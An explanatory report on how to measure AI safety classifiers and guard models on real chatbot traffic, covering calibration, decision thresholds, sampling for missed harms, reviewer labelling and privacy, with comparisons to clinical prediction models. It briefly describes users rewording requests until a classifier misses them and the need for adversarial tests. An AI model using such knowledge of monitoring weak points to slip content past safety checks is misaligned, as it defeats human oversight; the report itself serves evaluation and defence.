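The calibration slope, b, is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and a = 0, 75% of the conversations scored 0.9 are harmful, and so are 25% of those scored 0.1. A slope above 1 means the scores are not extreme enough.

Researchers usually estimate the calibration intercept, a, with the slope fixed at 1. The ideal intercept is 0. A negative intercept means the scores are too high on average, and a positive one means they are too low.

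The two kinds of error often occur together. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will die. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, and its pooled AUROC was a respectable 0.77. But only 65 patients died for every 100 deaths predicted, and the calibration slope was 0.50. In a new group of patients, the number of deaths could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 189% of the number predicted, so nobody could have known in advance whether to adjust the probabilities up or down.

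A model moved to a new setting can still rank cases well while its probabilities become inaccurate. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict which lung cancer patients would develop inflamed lungs after radiotherapy. They developed it on 580 patients and tested it, unchanged, on 100 at another hospital. AUROC was 0.708 in the first group and 0.718 in the second. The calibration slope in the second group was 1.133, fairly close to ideal, but the intercept was −1.043.

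An intercept of −1.043 means the real odds were about 35% of the predicted odds, since e^−1.043 is 0.35. A patient with a predicted risk of 40% had a real risk of roughly 19%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better. The predicted probabilities scored 0.207, which is worse than the 0.188 from giving every patient the group's average risk of 25%.

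The prior correction would have removed only part of this error. Pneumonitis occurred in 30.7% of the first group and 25% of the second, so the correction would have been a shift of −0.28, leaving about −0.76 due to something else. Some of that remainder may date from the model's development, because its Brier score there, 0.215, was also slightly worse than a constant prediction's. All of these figures are rough because the second group had only 25 cases of pneumonitis. The AUROC could plausibly have been as low as 0.58.

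The slope and intercept can also help to diagnose a safety classifier. If it was trained on balanced data, the prevalence of harm in real traffic is 0.1%, and nothing else has changed, the slope will be 1 and the intercept −6.9. A slope well below 1 would show that harmful and harmless conversations are harder to tell apart in real traffic than in the training data, which is the more likely result for a classifier trained on clear-cut synthetic dialogues.

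### How well calibrated guard models are

Studies of guard models usually report the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the model's verdicts into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of verdicts in it. The error is zero when average confidence matches the share of correct verdicts in every bin.

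Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on users' prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on chatbots' replies, at 11.4%. Several of the guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence but were wrong far more often than that confidence implies.

Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the text. The original Llama Guard had a calibration error of 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from another model, Solar. These figures come from only 69 and 45 replies, but the errors of other guards also varied widely between chatbots. Liu and colleagues suspect that guards trained on one model's replies learn patterns specific to that model. If so, a classifier trained on one generator's dialogues could have the same weakness.

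Newer guards are somewhat better calibrated. Lek and colleagues compared 13 models on seven test sets and found average calibration errors between 8.8%, for their own LLaDA-Guard, and 25.8%. Ranking texts well did not guarantee accurate probabilities. The largest version of Qwen3Guard ranked texts best on average, but its calibration error was 13.8%.

An average can also hide confident mistakes. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same calibration error, 12.7% and 12.6%. On log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, NemoGuard scored 0.50 and Llama Guard 4 scored 1.69. Llama Guard 4 therefore did worse on this measure than a model that answered "50%" every time, which would score 0.69.

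One of the seven sets contains only harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Calibration error on this set was 15% for LLaDA-Guard, 24% for the largest Qwen3Guard and 65% for the smaller Granite Guardian. Real traffic is also mostly harmless, but few of its prompts are this misleading, so the errors there should be smaller.

Other work has reduced calibration error without eliminating it. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models to be robust to changes in wording cut their calibration error by 35–40%, but the error was still between 23% and 29% on the BeaverTails test set. Na reports an error of only 4.3% for a guard that gives its verdict without reasoning, and 1.5% after a simple adjustment.

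Comparing errors across studies is risky. Liu and colleagues report an error of 19.8% for WildGuard on ToxicChat, while Lek and colleagues report 8.0%. Both groups name the same model and benchmark, so the difference presumably comes from details such as how each group formatted the prompts or computed the error.

The share of harmful prompts in a test set can also change which method looks best. Liu and colleagues tried an adjustment that measures a guard's bias on a blank message and then corrects all its verdicts for that bias. WildGuard gave a blank message a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the adjustment multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by about 200. WildGuard's error fell to 0.2% or less on the two test sets that contain only harmful prompts, but doubled to 39.0% on ToxicChat. Harm is much rarer in real traffic than in ToxicChat, so real traffic needs a large shift toward "safe"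 instead.

A low calibration error on real traffic doesn't guarantee that the high scores are accurate either. Suppose the example classifier gives every conversation it flags a score of 0.99 and is perfectly calibrated on the rest. At 0.1% prevalence, only 8% of the flagged conversations are harmful, so their scores are about 12 times too high. But flagged conversations make up only 1.1% of traffic, so the overall calibration error would be about 1%, lower than that of any guard in these studies. To detect the inflated scores, a developer has to check calibration among the high scores separately.

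### Probes trained on synthetic messages

McKenzie and colleagues checked the calibration of their activation probes, which were trained on synthetic messages to detect high-stakes conversations. On most of the outside datasets, the probes underestimated the probability that a conversation was high-stakes. Calibration was worst on a collection of mental health posts and a small set of doctor-patient dialogues, where each score bin held few examples.

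Prevalence can't explain this. Both the training data and the test sets were about half high-stakes, so the prior correction would have changed almost nothing. The probes must have been responding to differences in the texts or in how GPT-4o labelled them.

In live traffic, the same probes would probably overestimate the stakes. Suppose that 70% of the conversations scored at 0.5 in a balanced test are high-stakes, so the score is too low for that test. If only 1% of live conversations are high-stakes and nothing else changes, about 2% of the live conversations with this score will be high-stakes, and 0.5 is far too high. A developer who raised the scores to fit the balanced test would make them less accurate in live traffic.

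The balance of the test sets also affected how McKenzie and colleagues combined their probes with larger models. Because the probes were poorly calibrated, a score of 0.5 did not reliably mark the most uncertain cases. The researchers therefore sent the larger model the conversations with scores closest to the median. This makes sense when half the conversations are high-stakes, since the median then falls near the boundary between the two classes. If only one in a thousand is high-stakes, the median conversation is harmless, and the rule would send the larger model conversations that need no second look. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend this rule for a deployed system.

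### When a flag is worth raising

Whether 90 catches justify 999 false alarms depends on how much each is worth. Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure in 2006, called net benefit, that puts both on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of harmful conversations flagged, FP is the number of harmless ones flagged, and n is the total number of conversations. The threshold probability t is the probability of harm at which flagging becomes worthwhile. At t, the expected gain from a catch equals the expected loss from a false alarm, so t/(1 − t) is the loss from one false alarm divided by the gain from one catch. Using no classifier has a net benefit of 0.

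If a caught harm is worth ten false alarms, t/(1 − t) is 1/10 and t is 1/11, or 9.1%. At 0.1% prevalence, the example classifier's net benefit is

0.00090 − 0.00999 × 0.1 = −0.0001

The classifier does slightly worse than using none. For every 100,000 conversations, it catches 90 harmful ones, but the harm from its false alarms offsets the benefit of 99.9 catches. If its false positive rate fell to 0.1%, the false alarms would offset only 10 catches, leaving a net benefit equal to 80 catches with no false alarms.

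| Value of one catch, in false alarms | Threshold probability | Net catches per 100,000 at a 1% false positive rate | Net catches per 100,000 at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −909 | −10 |
| 10 | 9.1% | −10 | 80 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 80 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 89 | 90 |

The last column assumes that the classifier still catches 90% of harmful conversations. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms normally makes it catch fewer. But at ten to one, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% is still better than none as long as it catches more than 10% of harmful conversations.

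Net benefit is positive exactly when the positive predictive value is higher than t. The example classifier narrowly fails at ten to one because 8.3% of its flags are correct and it needs 9.1%. The result is therefore sensitive to prevalence. If 0.2% of conversations were harmful instead of 0.1%, the same classifier at the same exchange rate would have a net benefit of 80 catches per 100,000 conversations.

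With calibrated probabilities, a developer could flag every conversation whose probability of harm is above t. At 0.1% prevalence, a 9.1% probability of harm corresponds to a score of about 0.990 from a classifier trained on balanced data. A developer who forgot to correct for prevalence and set the threshold at a raw score of 0.091 would flag conversations with a chance of being harmful as low as one in 10,000.

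Medical researchers often avoid choosing a single exchange rate. They plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, and compare the model with treating everyone and treating no one. For Chen and colleagues, the threshold was the risk of pneumonitis at which a doctor would consider stricter limits on the lung dose or closer follow-up. They judged low to intermediate thresholds most relevant because those measures are worth taking even when pneumonitis is unlikely.

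### Who sets the exchange rate

Deciding how many false alarms to accept for each harmful conversation caught requires a judgement about how bad the harms and the mistakes are, which traffic data can't supply. In medicine, a patient can take part in the decision and will usually bear the consequences of both kinds of error. When a chatbot company picks a threshold, it makes the decision for its users and for other people they might hurt, often without announcing it.

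The trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms can be hard to recognise, even for the people who choose it. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set their thresholds. If the weights applied to the two error rates, as is common, one missed attack would count as much as about 100 false alarms at 0.1% prevalence. This is because there are 999 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so a single false alarm hardly changes the false positive rate.

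The number of false alarms worth accepting to catch one harmful answer also depends on what happens after a flag. A block stops a harmful answer immediately, but every false alarm interrupts someone with a legitimate request. Na tested a guard that rechecks an answer after each sentence and stops it if the score is too high. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers and 28.5% of harmless ones. If one answer in a thousand were harmful, the guard would interrupt about 300 harmless answers for each harmful one. Ordinary answers probably trigger it less often than the harmless answers in a safety benchmark, but the operator would still need to value each interception very highly or raise the threshold. A false block does less harm if a weaker model answers instead, as with biology questions on Fable 5.

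Sending a conversation for review harms the user less, at least at first. The user may never notice, although a stranger may read a private conversation. But human reviewers could not handle the false positive rates of 20% to 40% that McKenzie and colleagues accept for a first filter. Suppose a product has a million conversations a day and a review takes five minutes. At 0.1% prevalence, even with a 1% false positive rate, the example classifier would send about 10,900 conversations a day for review, enough work for more than 110 people working eight hours each. If the company has only 20 reviewers, extra false alarms will delay or prevent the review of harmful conversations.

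Catching a harmful conversation is also less useful if the review comes too late. A reviewer who reads it the next day can suspend the account, but can't take back instructions that the user has already copied. If a user threatens to act next week, a day's delay may not matter. A company could therefore reasonably set a high threshold for blocking and a lower one for review, and accept a different number of false alarms per catch for different harms.

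Net benefit counts every false alarm equally, even if the same people receive most of them. At the false positive rates of Kramár and colleagues' rolling-window probe, a security professional who asks 20 legitimate security questions a week would trigger it more than once a week on average. Someone who sends 20 ordinary harmless prompts a week would trigger it about once every seven weeks.

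## How to design a validation study on real traffic

A developer who has tested a classifier only on synthetic dialogues doesn't know its sensitivity or false positive rate on real traffic. Measuring them requires an external validation study. In medicine, such studies have sometimes shown that a well-regarded model performed worse than people believed.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a medical records software company, built a model that scores every hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had tested it adequately. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but when researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, the AUROC was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases,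 so its sensitivity was 33%. It raised alerts in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

Much of the gap came from how Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well under that definition by detecting signs that staff already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

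A safety classifier that reads the chatbot's replies could use a similar shortcut by relying on refusals or crisis hotline numbers, which show that the chatbot has already recognised the problem. A study should therefore report separately how often the classifier catches harm that the chatbot missed.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several external validations, so the Michigan result alone could not show how well it works elsewhere. Epic released a new version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92. But catching 60%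 of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 in one system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have caught a very different share of cases.

Exclusions also affect these figures. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. This removed 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. If the model would have missed all of them, including them would lower its sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

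### The steps of a study

The procedure that Riley and colleagues recommend for clinical models needs little change for a safety classifier:

1. Freeze the classifier and its threshold.
2. Define the traffic it will screen and what will happen after a flag.
3. Draw a sample in which every conversation had a known chance of selection.
4. Have people label the sample without seeing the classifier's scores.
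5. Estimate sensitivity, the false positive rate, calibration and net benefit, each with an interval.
6. Report the results for all traffic and for important subgroups.

Freezing the classifier means keeping everything that affects its scores unchanged, including its instructions and how it shortens long conversations. An activation probe's scores also depend on the chatbot it monitors, so updating the chatbot can change them. If the developer uses the sample to choose a better threshold, they need a fresh sample to measure the error rates at that threshold, because it will tend to look better than it is on the data used to choose it.

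The cleanest test is a shadow deployment, in which the classifier runs on live traffic and the company records its decisions without acting on them. Van Calster and colleagues explain that acting on a medical prediction can make it wrong, because treatment may prevent the predicted event. Similarly, if a classifier blocks a conversation halfway, reviewers can only guess how it would have continued. The company can keep users protected during the test by leaving its existing classifier active while the new one runs silently. Wong and colleagues' study used the reverse arrangement, in which the new sepsis model triggered the alerts while the old one kept scoring patients silently.

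The second step requires a more specific description than "real traffic". The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. The checklist includes the target population, the model's purpose and users, the dates of the data, and any differences between the development and evaluation data. A chatbot company might specify all conversations in its free app during October, in any language, and state that flagged conversations go to human reviewers.

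Convenient datasets often cover a narrower group than the people a model will be used on. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a health dataset that recruited only people aged 40 to 69, which leaves a model's accuracy for other ages uncertain. Public chat logs are similarly limited because they include only conversations that users agreed to share. A two-sample test can show how much the sample differs from the training dialogues, but not whether it represents the product's users.

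Before seeing the results, the developer should also decide how many false alarms it will accept for each catch. Otherwise it could pick whichever ratio makes the classifier look useful. Riley and colleagues recommend setting the medical equivalent in advance, after discussions with clinicians and patients.

Medical researchers often don't follow this advice themselves. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies. Only 12 reported how well a model ranked patients from outside the development data, 15 reported calibration, and 3 reported decision curves.

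### Why a random sample is not enough

Labeling a random sample of conversations works well for measuring the false positive rate. If reviewers read 5,000 conversations and the classifier flagged 50 of the harmless ones, the false positive rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 1.3%.

A simple random sample of traffic doesn't work for estimating sensitivity when harmful conversations are rare. If 0.04% of conversations are harmful, a sample of 5,000 will contain about two harmful ones, and there is a 14% chance that it will contain none. If it contains two and the classifier flags both, the estimated sensitivity is 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 100%.

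*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell et al., 2024) discusses a common rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 people who have the outcome and 100 who don't, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. It illustrates the danger of small samples by simulating 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the apparent risk ranged from 0 to about 30% by chance.

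Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the sample size from the precision required. For sensitivity, an approximate formula is

number of harmful conversations = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

Here s is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin of error. For an expected sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, the study needs about 61 harmful conversations. At a prevalence of 0.04%, finding that many by random sampling would mean reading about 154,000 conversations. At five minutes each, that would take one person more than six years of full-time work.

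### Checking what the classifier passed

Reviewing only flagged conversations takes much less work, and staff may be reading them anyway. This gives the positive predictive value but leaves out every harmful conversation that the classifier missed. Estimating sensitivity mainly from cases that a test has flagged causes *verification bias*.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates verification bias with a hypothetical cancer screening programme for 500 people. Most people with an abnormal scan get a biopsy, which shows whether they have cancer, but few people with a normal scan get one.

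| Scan | People | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But one in eight of the biopsied people with normal scans had cancer. If the same is true of everyone with a normal scan, about 50 of them had cancer, and the scan detected only 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

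Begg and Greenes proposed this correction in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that it uses the proportions of cases among people who were checked to estimate the number of cases among those who weren't. This assumes that, among people with the same test result, those who were checked were no more likely to be ill than those who weren't. Doctors may break this assumption by ordering biopsies for patients who worry them for reasons other than the test result.

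Researchers can avoid the problem by planning the checks in advance, a design called *two-phase sampling*. They first run the test on everyone, then check a sample from each result group, usually a much larger share of the positives than of the negatives. *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* describes a study that screened 290 injured children, then followed up all 85 classed as at risk and the first 92 of the 205 classed as low-risk. Taking the first 92 assumes that children who enrolled later were similar. A company with stored conversations can avoid that assumption by sampling at random.

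Suppose a classifier screens a million conversations, and reviewers read every flagged conversation and a random 10,000 of the others.

| Classifier's decision | Conversations | Read | Harmful among those read | Estimated harmful in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 998,000 | 10,000 | 1 | about 100 |

Among the conversations that reviewers read, the classifier caught 300 of 301 harmful ones, or 99.7%. But one harmful conversation in 10,000 implies about 100 in 998,000, so the estimated sensitivity is 300/400, or 75%.

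That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single conversation. Finding one in 10,000 is compatible with an underlying rate from 0.025 to 5.6 per 10,000. The classifier could therefore have missed between 3 and 556 harmful conversations, and its sensitivity could be from 35% to 99%.

If reviewers had found no harmful conversations in the unflagged sample, the formula would give a sensitivity of 100%. But when an event occurs zero times in *n* observations, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n* (the *rule of three*). At that limit, the classifier in this example would have missed about 300 harmful conversations, so its sensitivity could still be only 50%.

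Cronin and Vickers found this problem in published research. A study of a screening test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. It had 435 participants, of whom 122 had the definitive examination. One missed case would have lowered the corrected sensitivity to 70%.

Reading more unflagged conversations narrows the interval, but slowly. If reviewers read 100,000 of them and found 10 harmful ones, the estimate would still be 75%, with an interval of 62% to 86%.

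A developer might hope to avoid this work by calculating the amount of harm from the flag rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula does this:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

If the flag rate is 1.089%, the false positive rate 1% and the sensitivity 90%, the prevalence is 0.1%. But if the developer measures the false positive rate as 1.1%, the formula gives a negative prevalence. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, warns that the corrected count becomes meaningless when prevalence is near 0.1%. It applies the formula only to reports selected by a first search, about 78% of which are real cases.

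### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

Most unflagged conversations are plainly harmless, so reviewers can find more misses by reading those that scored just below the threshold. Suppose a developer divides the 998,000 unflagged conversations into the 18,000 with the highest scores and the remaining 980,000. Reviewers read 5,000 from each group and find 22 harmful conversations in the high-scoring group and none in the other.

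Counting each miss once would give a sensitivity of 300/322, or 93%. This is too high, because each sampled conversation from the high-scoring group represents 3.6 conversations (18,000/5,000), and each one from the low-scoring group represents 196. With these weights, the 22 misses represent about 79 missed conversations, and the estimated sensitivity is 300/379, or 79%.

The low-scoring group is now the main source of uncertainty. If reviewers had found one harmful conversation there, it would have added 196 to the estimated misses and lowered the sensitivity to 52%. They found none, but the group could still contain nearly 600. The developer has measured the near misses well but learned less about low-scoring misses than it would have by reading 10,000 unflagged conversations at random, because reviewers read only half as many from that group.

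This kind of sampling therefore helps more when the classifier gives its misses fairly high scores. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) used it to test a language model that finds rare passages about wages in notes of meetings with companies. In a simulation that took 60 passages from each tenth of the score range, the spread of the sensitivity estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 under random sampling. But a classifier trained on clear-cut synthetic dialogues may give disguised requests very low scores. A developer can partly guard against this by also using user reports or a different kind of classifier to choose which conversations to read. With correct weights, a poor choice makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

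*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a finer version for a content platform. Each item's probability of selection, *p*, depends on its risk score and how many people saw it, and its label is weighted by 1/*p*. Items with no score receive a typical one so they can still be sampled. A chatbot company needs a similar rule for conversations its classifier failed to process, such as very long ones. The risk score affects only which items get reviewed and never counts as a label.

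Calibration estimates need the same weights and a separate check of the highest scores. Sorting the sample into ten equal groups is too coarse for this check, as Riley and colleagues found with a model that predicts death after a heart attack. If a safety classifier flags 0.2% of a million conversations, the top tenth contains all 2,000 flagged conversations and 98,000 others.

### Labelling the sample

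When harm is rare, even a small error rate among reviewers can greatly distort the sensitivity estimate. Suppose reviewers wrongly call one harmless conversation in a thousand harmful. In the sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations, they would report about 10 harmless conversations as misses, along with one real miss. The estimated number of misses in all unflagged traffic would rise from 100 to about 1,100, and the estimated sensitivity would fall from 75% to 21%.

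At least one more person should therefore read every apparent miss. A second reviewer should also read some of the conversations that the first passed, because rereading the apparent misses won't find harm that the first reviewer overlooked.

Experts often disagree even when they read carefully. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that mental health clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a chatbot's response was desirable. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. A study can show how much such disagreement matters by calculating sensitivity twice, first counting a conversation as harmful if any reviewer says so, and then only if most do. Collins and colleagues ask researchers to describe the qualifications and demographic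 characteristics of people who make subjective judgements.

Reviewers should not know which conversations the classifier flagged. If they know, they may look harder for harm in those conversations and skim the rest, which would inflate both the positive predictive value and the sensitivity. The simplest safeguard is to shuffle the 2,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged conversations into one queue and hide the scores. Labels that staff gave when deciding whether to suspend an account are a poor substitute for blind review, because the staff knew about the flag.

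An LLM judge, a language model that labels conversations in place of a human reviewer, could read all 998,000 unflagged conversations, but it may miss the same harmful ones as the classifier. Suppose the classifier caught 300 harmful conversations and missed 100. A judge that usually finds 80% of harmful conversations might find only 20 of those 100 if the same euphemisms mislead it. If people check only what the judge flags, the classifier's sensitivity will appear to be 300/320, or 94%, when it is really 300/400, or 75%. Such shared misses are especially likely if the judge is the model that wrote the training dialogues.

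The solution is to treat the judge as another classifier and have people read a random sample of the conversations it passed, as *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) did for a mental health chatbot. The judge can also help choose which conversations people read, provided the estimate is weighted to correct for how they were chosen.

### Messages, conversations and users

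The results also depend on whether a study counts messages, conversations or users. Wong and colleagues evaluated the new sepsis model in two ways at the same thresholds. When they counted each hospital visit once, its sensitivity was 60% and its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%. When they treated every 15-minute score as a separate prediction of sepsis within four hours, its sensitivity was 25% to 44% and its positive predictive value was 2% to 4%.

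A classifier that scores every message presents the same choice. If one flag anywhere in a conversation counts as a catch, a longer conversation gives the classifier more chances to catch a real case, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. Prevalence also depends on whether the study counts messages or users. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but 0.07% of users sent such a message in a given week.

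In some cases, no single conversation shows the harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes users who show subtle signs of harmful intent in one conversation and make an ordinary-looking request in another. A reviewer who reads only the second will label it harmless, and the study will count the classifier's decision to pass it as correct. Reviewing more conversations one at a time can't reveal these misses.

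A study can address this by sampling users and showing reviewers several weeks of each user's conversations. This takes longer and exposes far more of each person's life. OpenAI handles the problem in its product with short notes about earlier warning signs, which it keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. Reviewers could work from similar notes, but they would miss anything the model left out.

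### Results for subgroups

Collins and colleagues ask for results with confidence intervals for each important subgroup. Medical studies usually divide patients by characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. A chatbot company may not know these details about its users, but it can compare results across languages, topics and conversation lengths.

False positive rates are easy to compare. Suppose that 5% of the million conversations in the example are in Hindi and that the classifier works equally well on them. Reviewers would find about 85 false alarms among 50,000 Hindi conversations, a rate of 0.17%, with an interval of about 0.14% to 0.21%. The study would easily detect a rate twice as high in Hindi as in other languages.

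Sensitivity is much harder to estimate. The flagged conversations would include about 15 harmful ones in Hindi, and the unflagged sample would include about 500 Hindi conversations, probably none of them harmful. By the rule of three, the classifier could have missed up to 300 harmful Hindi conversations, so its sensitivity in Hindi could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. A company that wants to know whether the classifier protects Hindi speakers needs to sample many more of their conversations and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

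### Privacy and consent

In the example, strangers read 9,999 harmless private conversations to find a harmful one that the classifier missed. The users may have done nothing to justify this intrusion. Sampling by score reduces the number of conversations to read, but reviewers must still read some with low scores.

Medical research has established procedures for such cases. Ethics boards approved Wong and colleagues' study and waived consent because they judged the risk to patients minimal. Each health system analysed its own records, and the researchers pooled only the results. Collins and colleagues ask every study to name its ethics committee and describe the consent or waiver. A chatbot company could similarly let outside researchers design the study and check the analysis while the conversations stay inside the company.

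Asking each user for consent respects privacy better, but it can bias the sample. Suppose half of ordinary conversations come from users who agree, and only a fifth of harmful ones do. A true prevalence of 0.04% would then appear to be 0.016%. Sensitivity could also look too high if users who agree state their aims more openly than those who refuse.

Other privacy protections also limit the study. Removing names and places from a conversation can hide that a threat concerns a real person. A company also can't sample conversations that it has deleted or promised never to store. These limits may be justified, but the study should report how much traffic they exclude, because the results don't apply to that traffic.

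### Where the medical comparison fails

In medicine, later events often show whether a prediction was right. Doctors can use test results and the course of the illness to judge whether a patient had sepsis, even if it was unclear at the time. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says they can know this with certainty. That is a little too strong, because the dispute over Epic's first model was partly about how to define sepsis, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* examines the same issue for the second model.

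A chatbot company usually sees only the conversation, so if someone asks which cleaning products produce a toxic gas when mixed, it rarely learns whether the person was being careful or planning to hurt someone. The cases where it does learn, such as through a police investigation, are not a fair sample, because the company hears about them only when harm has occurred and someone has connected it to the chatbot.

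Company policy also decides what counts as harmful. OpenAI warns that its estimates of how many users are in distress may change materially as it refines its definitions. A validation study therefore needs to state which version of the policy its reviewers applied. A company that has kept the conversations can relabel the same sample if the policy changes. Two companies can also report different sensitivities for the same classifier because one bans something the other allows.

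Finally, some chatbot users try to avoid detection, whereas patients don't usually try to hide their illness from a prediction model. These users can reword a request until the classifier misses it, and may then share the wording that worked. A random sample of traffic will contain very few of these attempts, and reviewers may miss some of the same requests that the classifier does.

Developers therefore also need adversarial tests, in which skilled people or models try to get harmful requests past the classifier. They should report the results separately from those for ordinary traffic, because a combined figure depends on how many attacks the testers wrote and so isn't useful. Suppose the classifier catches 300 of 400 harmful conversations in ordinary traffic and 400 of 1,000 test attacks. The combined sensitivity is 50%. If the testers had written 10,000 attacks and the classifier had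 caught the same share of them, the combined sensitivity would have been 41%.

OpenAI deliberately chooses difficult cases to test ChatGPT's responses in mental health conversations, and says that the error rates don't represent average traffic. For an adversarial test of a classifier, readers also need to know how many attempts the attackers had and whether they could see which ones were flagged. If a classifier stops 95% of single attempts, at least one of 20 independent attempts will get through 64% of the time, and attackers who learn from each failure should do better.

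## What tests on published chat logs have found

Only a company that holds its users' conversations can validate a classifier on its own traffic. Outside researchers use public chat logs instead, mainly the following three.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people chatted | Two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena | Vicuna demo |
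| Period | April 2023 to April 2024 | April to August 2023 | 30 March to 12 April 2023 |
| Size | 1,039,785 conversations | 1,000,000 conversations | 10,166 opening messages |
| Chatbots | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 25, mostly Vicuna | Vicuna |
| Source of labels | Two automatic tools | One automatic tool | Four researchers, after an automatic screen |
| Share labelled harmful | 10.46% of user messages, by either tool | 5% of conversations | 7.10% of messages |

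Vicuna is an early open chatbot, and Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare the answers of two models. None of the services required an account. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes giving free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed, on two separate screens, to have their chats published.

The automatic labels are a poor standard for measuring sensitivity. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service and an open-source tool, Detoxify, on the WildChat messages. OpenAI's service flagged only 46% of the user messages that Detoxify flagged, and Detoxify flagged 62% of those that OpenAI's service flagged. The researchers read examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. A test against either tool's labels would therefore not count the harmful messages that a classifier caught and the tool missed. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in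 *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, also found many harmful conversations that OpenAI's service had not flagged, so they expect the true share of harmful conversations to be higher than 5%.

### Why the logs are only a stand-in

The people in these logs chose unusual services. Zhao and colleagues think most WildChat users work in or around IT, and that anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that required registration. Zheng and colleagues describe their users as mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) calls the LMSYS conversations "evaluation sessions", in which people probe and compare chatbots.

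Even on one website, the prevalence of harm depended heavily on the chatbot. OpenAI's service flagged a user message in 3% of LMSYS conversations with the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna and in 23% with the 33-billion-parameter version. Most of the flagged conversations with the larger model were sexual. A developer who used one chatbot's prevalence to estimate the other's would be off by a factor of about seven.

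The mix of topics also varies between logs. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring them, finds a cluster of requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Sexual content makes up 89% of the user messages that OpenAI's service flagged in WildChat, and appears in 62% of the flagged LMSYS conversations. Only 863 of the million LMSYS conversations were flagged for self-harm. The labels cover sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm, so developers can't use them directly to test a classifier for cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

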